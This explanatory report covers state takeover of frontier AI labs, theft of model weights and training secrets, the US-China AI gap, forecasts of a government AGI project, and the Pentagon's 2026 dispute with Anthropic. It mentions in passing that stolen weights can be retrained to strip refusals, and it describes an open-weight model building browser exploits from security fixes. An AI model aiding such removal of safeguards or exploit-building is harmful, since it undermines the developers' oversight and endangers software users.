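# Nationalisation of AI research and state theft of foreign AI technology

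## What governments could take from an AI lab, and where the United States and China stand

Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. If advanced AI comes to determine military power, a government will have to decide whether to leave the technology to private companies at home and to rivals abroad. It could take control of labs in its own country, steal from labs in other countries, or both. Its targets would be frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek.

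Nationalisation means that a state takes ownership or full operational control of private AI development. In soft nationalisation, state control grows more slowly, through contracts, orders, reviews and ownership stakes, while the company stays formally private. The boundary between the two is blurry, because a lab with private shareholders may still have little freedom if its largest customer is the defence ministry and it needs official permission to release a model.

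It is also not always clear what counts as theft. Hacking into a lab's servers or bribing an employee is plainly theft, but distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is harder to classify. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the practice is uncontroversial when the model's owner agrees. The dispute is over labs that distil a competitor's model without permission, which they can do through a customer account without breaking in.

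Safety, which is also distinct from security, means preventing an AI system from causing serious harm, whether someone misuses it or it acts in ways its makers did not intend. Security means preventing the system from being stolen. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of a lab's models from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of attacker it can withstand. A lab can be strong on one and weak on the other, for example if it guards a dangerous model well. Safety investment is the money, staff and compute a lab uses, and the delay it accepts, to lower the chance of serious harm. Delay counts because a lab that holds a model back for testing gives up some of its lead, meaning how far it is ahead of its nearest rival in months or in capability.

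### What there is to take

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its responses. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) puts the size of Kimi K3, the flagship model of the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. A thief who copies a lab's weights gets a working model without paying for the training and can train it further to remove its refusals. The lab cannot monitor the results or cut off access.

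The thief still needs AI chips, because the weights have to be in the chips' memory while the model runs. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip will have 144 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, so one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 would fill the memory of about twenty. Any government could get that many. Running thousands of copies at once, for analysis or hacking, requires whole data centres. Stolen weights also become outdated, because they are the model as it was on the day of the theft, and nobody can work out from them how to train its successor.

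That knowledge is part of a lab's algorithmic secrets, the unpublished know-how of training better models, which is held in code, documents and people's heads. It lets whoever takes it build new models, so it probably keeps its value longer than any one set of weights. It may also be growing more important. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that Chinese and American labs do the first stage of training on largely the same internet material, and that gains increasingly come from later stages, which use specialised data. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that these later stages took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026. If that is right, more of what separates one lab from another is now hidden from outsiders. Whoever takes the secrets still has to pay for the training, and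 some of the skill cannot be written down.

Nobody can copy compute, the specialised chips and data centres that labs use to train and run models. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick), draws 170 megawatts and cost about $6.4 billion, according to *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres. A government can seize such a site on its own territory, but abroad it has to buy chips, smuggle them or rent time on them. 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that also covers AI risk, reports that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase. They had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, and planned to train a model and fly home with its weights, leaving the chips behind. A state that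 seizes a data centre has the machines but still needs a model to run on them, people who can keep improving that model, and a supply of newer chips.

Staff are the hardest asset to take. A government can seize a company's shares by decree, but it cannot make researchers do good work, and in most countries they can resign. A foreign government has to recruit them, and by Qian's figures China has had limited success. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Pay at Chinese labs is roughly an eighth of the American level, and researchers there can test fewer ideas because compute is scarce. The assets therefore depend on one another, since researchers bring algorithmic secrets with them but can do little with their skills or those secrets without chips.

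Nationalising a lab gives a government its model weights, secrets, compute and staff, provided the staff stay. Theft gives it copies of the weights and secrets and perhaps a few recruits, but almost never compute. The victim of theft may not notice, because it keeps everything it had and loses only its lead.

### The gap in capability

The gain from theft depends on how far apart the countries are. Analysts usually measure the gap as the number of months between the release of a new Chinese model and the earlier release of the American model it matches. This figure is based on past releases, so it does not show how long a Chinese lab will need to reach today's American frontier.

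Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, reached a similar estimate by another method. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then, and put it about eight months behind. The method, borrowed from the scoring of school exams, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where the curve σ turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and scaled the abilities so that every 200 points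 triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek V4 solves it half the time.

DeepSeek's own tests put its model only about two months behind. The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test built by CAISI, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI had committed to its suite of tests beforehand, which counts in its favour. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suspects the agency of a political agenda. It counters CAISI's claim of a widening gap with an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap has stayed fairly constant. The index challenges CAISI's claim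 that the gap is widening more than its estimate that the gap is eight months.

Another comparison suggests a narrower gap for 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the closed leaders are American, so the national gap on that index has probably also been close to four months. Epoch equates even this gap to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

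Other estimates put the two countries near parity. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3% in early October, based on LiveBench scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for an Anthropic model. These figures deserve less weight because a percentage difference in scores does not convert into time, and because the same two models can be six points apart on one test and 34 on another, as in CAISI's results.

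Kimi K3 shows how quickly such rankings go out of date. On its release in July 2026, it beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding (the visible part of websites), and Axios declared the American lead over in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It had never matched the leading models in every area. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI placed it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

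In late November, the leading Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points, and the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. Tom's Hardware took these scores and tighter American controls as signs that the gap could grow to nine months, though Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method in a way that put the Chinese models somewhat further behind. Nearly all of these estimates fall between four and nine months, and six to eight is a reasonable guess for the end of 2026.

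### The gap in compute

The difference in hardware is much larger. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. 80,000 Hours gives the American advantage as roughly 16 to one. Part of the discrepancy may lie in the difference between where a chip sits and who owns or uses it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway, and most of the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad is in Malaysia and Singapore. Smuggled chips are another hole in the statistics, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its separate estimates of compute by owner. (The "China" in those estimates means companies based in China. It does not mean that the Chinese state owns the chips.)

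The United States is even further ahead in manufacturing, by about 50 to one according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese firms cannot buy the most advanced chip-making machines, and they are short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two 2028 figures shows that Huawei would still be about a hundredfold behind in total computing power.

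China therefore relies on foreign hardware. According to 80,000 Hours, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027. The US Department of Commerce recently tightened its rules on renting such chips to Chinese companies. Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, has postponed releases as a result, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware.

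Given all this, Chinese models are surprisingly good. 80,000 Hours cites researchers' estimates that on computing power alone they should be about 13 months behind. Efficient engineering and distillation each explain part of the difference, but how much each contributes is disputed.

### Open weights

Most Chinese labs publish the weights of their best models, and most American ones do not. Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model from the start, but Alibaba has kept its large Qwen 4 model closed. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, which 80,000 Hours attributes partly to the difficulty of charging for something that anyone can download.

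An American agency can usually download the weights of a leading Chinese model, so it would have to spy only for training methods and for models that the labs have not released. A Chinese agency that wants the weights of Claude or GPT has to steal them.

Open release also lets a capability spread quickly beyond its maker. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, worked backwards from published security fixes to build attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Each attack cost about $1,000. The researchers ran the experiment offline and could not do the same on Chrome. But anyone with the hardware can run the model, and neither Zhipu nor the Chinese government could now recall it.

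### Why a few months matter

In Washington, the US lead over China is cited as a reason to move fast. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the same lead to argue for caution. He thinks democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as they are ahead, because beyond that point projects under the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stricter controls on Chinese rivals, but his reasoning does not depend on it. A developer with an eight-month lead can spend two months on testing, while one with a one-month lead probably will not.

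Qian doubts that any lead would satisfy the people who make this argument. None of Qian's contacts in Washington had a clear answer when asked how far ahead would be enough, and the policies on offer imply that more is always better. On this account, the lead matters to American politics mainly as a source of anxiety, whatever the benchmarks show. That seems right about the rhetoric, but there is still a practical worry about particular capabilities. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, was the first to raise serious national security concerns, and China should have its equal within months. A defender that has such a model first can use the interval to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems.

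For China, the same interval means that a rival has tools China lacks, and this happens again with every generation of models. China's dependence on American chips worsens its position, because Washington can restrict the supply at any time. The Chinese government is willing to accept some delay to escape that dependence. When the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, to protect its own chip industry. Stolen weights would immediately close the capability gap for one generation of models, but they would not relieve the chip shortage.

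## Why military pressure could bring AI research under state control

A handful of private companies own the American lead in AI. Some observers expect Washington to take it out of their hands once officials come to see AI as a weapon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in June 2024, in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a chapter of a book-length online essay. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do any mental work as well as people can, and about superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than people. His argument has four steps:

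1. Superintelligence will be so powerful that a lead of a few months could decide a war.
2. Private labs cannot keep it from foreign spies.
3. No government will leave such a weapon under the command of a company.
4. The government will therefore take charge of building it.

Aschenbrenner offers this mainly as a prediction, though he also thinks that a government project is the least bad option.

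### How well the premises hold up

Aschenbrenner expects AI to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. AI's military value today is much more limited. Models can find and exploit flaws in software, for example, which is useful to any intelligence agency but does not win a war. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. On that view, China, whose models are six to eight months behind, already has most of the value that the United States gets from AI.

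Aschenbrenner's case depends on his expectation that AI systems will take over AI research and make a decade's progress in a year. At that rate, an eight-month lead would equal nearly seven years of progress at the ordinary pace, which could well be decisive in a war. Without such an acceleration, a lead of a few months seems unlikely to settle one.

A government may act on its fear of a rival even if the fear is unjustified. The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared a German one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler had decided in June 1942 not to rush a bomb, because his experts thought it would take three to four years and come too late. Washington's fear of China therefore matters more for predicting its actions than whether the fear is justified.

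It is plausible that labs cannot defend themselves alone against a determined foreign intelligence service. Aschenbrenner thinks that adequate security would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work in rooms built to protect state secrets and physical protection of the data centres, and that only the government can provide some of these measures. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and asserts that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has people or access inside them. A few proven cases would not be enough to establish that claim, because it covers every lab.

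A lab can get government help with security without being nationalised. In November 2026, the US Department of Justice set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign states. Attorney General Todd Blanche said at the time that "American innovators" would continue to develop the technology, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). State control also does not guarantee secrecy, since Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb from a project run by the US Army.

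The question of command is more difficult. Aschenbrenner compares a private superintelligence to a nuclear arsenal under Elon Musk's control, and he thinks that the head of a lab that had one might be able to overthrow the government. He trusts the state more because its courts, its constitution and its generals' habit of refusing illegal orders have lasted for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed at their first test. (He probably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days.)

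Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, shares the worry that a few chief executives make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. But she notes that the American president can also order a nuclear launch alone, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. A government takeover could move power over AI from the chief executives to the president, unless Congress or the courts had a say in how the president used it.

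Governments let companies make most weapons. Boeing can build stealth fighters if it sells them only to the government. The rule is stricter for nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner notes that private firms help make the components but may never possess a complete weapon. AI models are hard to classify this way, because the same model may be able to write a shop's software and attack a power grid. A government could reserve the most dangerous versions for itself and leave the rest on the market without taking over any lab.

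*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that investment will keep growing, that it will produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but disputes that the government will take over the labs as a result. One reader, commenting on the essay, defends the forecast of a takeover, arguing that the theft of an AGI's weights would be a huge threat to national security, so the government would have to become closely involved. The reader suggests that this involvement may have started when a former head of the National Security Agency joined the board of a leading lab. That seems right, but one board seat falls far short of control of the company.

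### Aschenbrenner's timetable and events up to December 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. Officials would ask whether the country needed a new version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. A government AGI project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would vote trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected superintelligence to arrive by 2030.

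National security officials have become involved roughly on schedule. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In October, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The Force started work later that month and told labs to report rogue behaviour by their systems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

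The labs have neither merged nor come under government command. On 3 December, the Force's officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had all signed an accord with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of its models, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January 2027. The government set the dates for these promises, but the companies will supervise themselves.

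The forecast could still prove right, since its window runs to 2028. Aschenbrenner also expected the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb, so a slow start in 2026 would not have surprised him. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

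A bigger problem is that Aschenbrenner left the project's form very open. He wrote that it "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization" and that a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing might be enough. If a large defence contract counts, the forecast is almost sure to come true. His predictions that the labs would merge, move to a secure site and come under a government chain of command are more specific, and none of these was publicly known to have happened by December 2026.

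### Soft nationalisation as the likelier course

Responding to Aschenbrenner, the AI governance researchers Cheng and Katzke instead predict that soft nationalisation will advance as the US government's security worries grow. They describe thirteen sets of measures, ranging from mild to drastic. To influence a lab's management, the government could place advisers inside it, then take seats on the board, and finally choose the executives. The United States took that kind of control of two mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, in 2008. The government could also ask for reports on large training runs, then require approval in advance, and in an extreme case ban them. Cheng and Katzke see full nationalisation as a last resort.

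Sceptics of nationalisation mainly argue that Washington can probably get what it wants without a takeover. If it wants to keep models away from China and have them available for defence, security rules, contracts and limits on customers may be enough. A takeover would also be extremely hard to carry out. Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion and have closely integrated their AI labs with the rest of their business, and their shareholders would fight a seizure in the courts and in Congress. Officials would also worry that ending competition between the labs would make the country lose its lead.

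These obstacles matter less the more frightened the government is. Concern about a company's share price would probably not stop a president who believed that China was months away from a decisive weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic are easier targets than Google's lab, because a government could take them over without breaking up a larger company. American officials have also become more willing for the government to own shares in companies. According to Lichtenberg, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the Trump administration holds stakes in about 20 companies.

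Cheng and Katzke respond that ownership is not the same as control, and that a government worried about weapons and cyberattacks may have little use for a lab's commercial business. They also think policymakers will take years to become as alarmed as AI researchers, and will try smaller measures in the meantime.

Events in 2026 fit Cheng and Katzke's account better than Aschenbrenner's, but they support it less than it might seem, because almost any new rule for AI labs could count as a step towards soft nationalisation. The two predictions differ clearly only in a crisis, when Aschenbrenner expects the labs to end up in one national project and Cheng and Katzke expect the government to try stricter controls on separate companies first.

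### The Manhattan Project as a model

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a Manhattan Project for AI, a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission advises Congress on the security risks of trade with China. The proposal was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted for.

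Despite its name, the programme the Commission proposed was soft nationalisation at most, because the government would pay private labs and give them priority for equipment. Congress would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before all others. The rating system is based on the US Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require firms to prioritise orders needed for national defence. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies.

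The Commission's case for urgency was also weak. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence "threadbare". Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips supports the critics, since a government that put the race to AGI above everything else would have allowed the purchases. The slogan still spread, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons records.

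The original Manhattan Project was a state project from the start, and the Army took charge of it in 1942. Private organisations did much of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. But they were contractors, and the government owned the plants, the material and the bombs.

Congress made the arrangement permanent in peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the project to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Act made the government the owner of all fissile material, barred patents on atomic weapons and made information about building them secret by law, even if a private researcher had discovered it. Congress did not allow companies to own nuclear reactors until 1954, and then only under licence. A similar AI law would make the government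 the only owner of the most capable models and classify the labs' algorithmic secrets.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 shows that the United States can keep a whole technology off the market for years in peacetime. It is much less useful as a guide to how the government would acquire AI, because the government already owned nearly everything the Act covered and Congress had no shareholders to buy out.

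Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* puts forward as a model an older case in which the state also kept something it had built. During the First World War, President Wilson ordered a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to supply ingredients for explosives. Henry Ford bid for them in 1921, but Congress turned him down and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. To nationalise AI, the state would have to take it from its owners, because the main developers, the patents and the investment are all private, as Poneman (2024) points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*.

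Private money also removes one of the main reasons for a state project. Only a government would have paid for the atomic bomb. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American economic output in a year, or about $100 billion today. OpenAI's data-centre venture, Stargate, plans to invest roughly that much each year, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis.

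Unlike the atomic bomb, which only the government bought, AI models have customers all over the world. Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $47 billion a year by May 2026, according to Lichtenberg. If the government took over a lab and stopped selling its models, taxpayers would have to replace the lost income. If it kept selling them, foreign companies would have to decide whether to send their data to an arm of the US government, and many would probably look for another supplier, which would give Chinese labs a chance to win their business.

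Aschenbrenner points out that civilian nuclear power became a private business after the government had built the bomb, and he expects companies to sell civilian uses of superintelligence once the dangerous period is over. But AI is already used in millions of offices, so it would have to move from the market to the military, the reverse of what happened with nuclear technology. The government's Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in scientific research, leaves private partners in place. CAFE contrasts it with the original Manhattan Project, which built a weapon that the government owned.

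### What industry figures said in 2026, and the case against state control

Several prominent people in the industry talked about nationalisation in 2026, and all of them had something to gain or lose. Futurism reported that early in the year, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Sam Altman said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current course. According to Lichtenberg, Altman had also been privately suggesting to officials that the government take a stake in AI companies. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, and a government that owns part of a company has a reason to keep it from failing.

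Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told a technology conference more bluntly that companies would bring nationalisation on themselves if they took away white-collar jobs and refused to work with the military. In June, he said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the frontier labs, and that he had been warning other chief executives for six months. Palantir sells software to the armed forces, so Karp benefits if other technology companies decide that working with the military is the safe choice. His advice in June, however, was mostly about jobs. He said companies should stop blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes.

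David Sacks opposed nationalisation of AI, writing that it "will accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" and warning of a social credit system like China's. Sacks is a technology investor and had advised Trump on AI while the administration was promoting deregulation, so he was defending both his own policy and the value of private companies. Trump endorsed government stakes in AI companies a few hours after Sacks wrote this.

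Sacks was attacking a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would make the largest AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. Sanders wanted to share out the profits and give the public a vote on company boards. Trump also presented his idea as a partnership for the public. The most concrete push for ownership in 2026 therefore came from worries about jobs and wealth. Those worries play little part in Aschenbrenner's argument, so he may be right that the state will step in but wrong about why.

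Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) rejects state control whatever the reason. Thierer regards markets as a process of discovery, in which many companies try different ideas and customers find out which ones work. He argues that under nationalisation, officials would decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to pursue, and progress would stagnate. He thinks equity stakes and profit-sharing deals have the same fault as outright ownership. He also sees state control as a threat to free speech, and would deal with the risks through broad taxes and general regulation instead.

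In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for the opposite policy. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and says a few oligarchs should not control it while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he added that he wanted expropriation and would never support a rescue of the owners. That answers Thierer's complaint about governments propping up favoured firms, but not Thierer's worry about freedom. Ackerman objects that the labs are embedding themselves in the security state, but a seizure could give the security state direct control of their technology.

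Aschenbrenner shares Thierer's general faith in private enterprise but makes an exception for superintelligence. He would reply that competition may well produce better models faster, but that this doesn't help if China steals them. Thierer's reasoning also applies to military competition, however, because a state monopoly that slowed American progress would reduce the lead it was supposed to protect.

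There is also disagreement about whether regulation would be enough. A law could require labs to vet their staff and guard their weights while leaving them in private hands. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation might work if AI develops slowly, but thinks it would fail in a year when the situation changed every week and officials had to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. If progress continues at roughly its present pace, legislators have time to write such rules and inspectors to enforce them, so the military case for taking over the labs is weak.

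## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to dictate the terms on which the frontier lab Anthropic sold it AI. It wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to permit two uses. The Pentagon threatened to compel the company to supply it, then blacklisted it instead. Nobody proposed taking over Anthropic, so this was at most soft nationalisation, but it shows how officials may respond when a lab refuses their terms.

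Much of the record is public because Anthropic sued. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. She ruled for Anthropic on most points, but almost all the facts in her chronology were undisputed.

### The contract and the two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

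The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting an AI system kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition, and it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

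In autumn 2025, the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. The emails were polite throughout, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

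Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he gave The New York Times an interview on the subject in February. The press quoted Hegseth saying his department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### The ultimatum of February 2026

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said his other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers defence systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without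 the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, like the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military to have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

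The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and the next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### What the Defense Production Act could have compelled

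Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make a company accept defence orders and give them priority. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime, though the maximum fine is $10,000.

The Act would most naturally let the Pentagon demand an AI model that a lab already sells, or get priority access to the computing capacity to run it. But the Pentagon already had Claude, and it is unclear whether the Act covers its demand for different terms. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders forbid suppliers to give the government worse terms than comparable customers, but let them turn down a buyer who will not meet their regular terms of sale or who wants something they do not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy is one of those regular terms. The Pentagon could have answered that terms of sale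 cover matters like price and delivery, and do not let a supplier decide how the military uses what it has bought.

Changing the model itself would be a bigger step. Claude learns in training to decline some requests, and a contract clause would not change that. Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so it would have to train a replacement. An order to do so looks more like an order to design a new product than to deliver an existing one. Anthropic would probably also have objected on free-speech grounds. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court has ruled on these questions.

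### How a supply-chain-risk designation works

A designation lets the Pentagon refuse to buy from a company and require its own contractors to keep that company's products out of military work. It does not let the Pentagon demand anything from the company, including the removal of a restriction from a model or contract, though it can make keeping the restriction very expensive.

Hegseth relied on two laws. One, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, arose from Congress's concern in 2010 that global supply chains had exposed military networks to attack. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, such as one used for intelligence, for commanding troops or inside a weapon. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work,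 and notify Congress. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

Section 3252 applies only to those systems and the equipment that goes into them. It gives the secretary no power over other agencies, and it does not let him stop an aircraft maker from using Claude in its payroll department. His announcement of 27 February, which banned all commercial activity with Anthropic, therefore went far beyond what the section allows.

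The other law, Section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The difference between "adversary" and "any person" later decided much of the litigation.

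Hegseth's two threats seem to contradict each other. Lin noted that using the Defense Production Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a threat. The two can be partly reconciled, because an army that depends on a supplier has more to fear from that supplier's refusals. On that reading, Anthropic's restrictions worried the Pentagon because Claude was so useful.

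But Michael's memo alleged that Anthropic might go beyond refusal and disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It is hard to believe that officials seriously feared sabotage when they planned to keep using Claude for up to six months and were still negotiating a contract for it. The two threats make more sense as ways to press Anthropic to accept the same clause.

### The case for each side

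The Pentagon's main argument is that the elected president and Congress should decide how the armed forces use AI, rather than Amodei, whom nobody elected. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the armed forces would still have to obey every law on surveillance and weapons. If suppliers could add their own limits, those limits might differ, and commanders would have to check a contract before they acted. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

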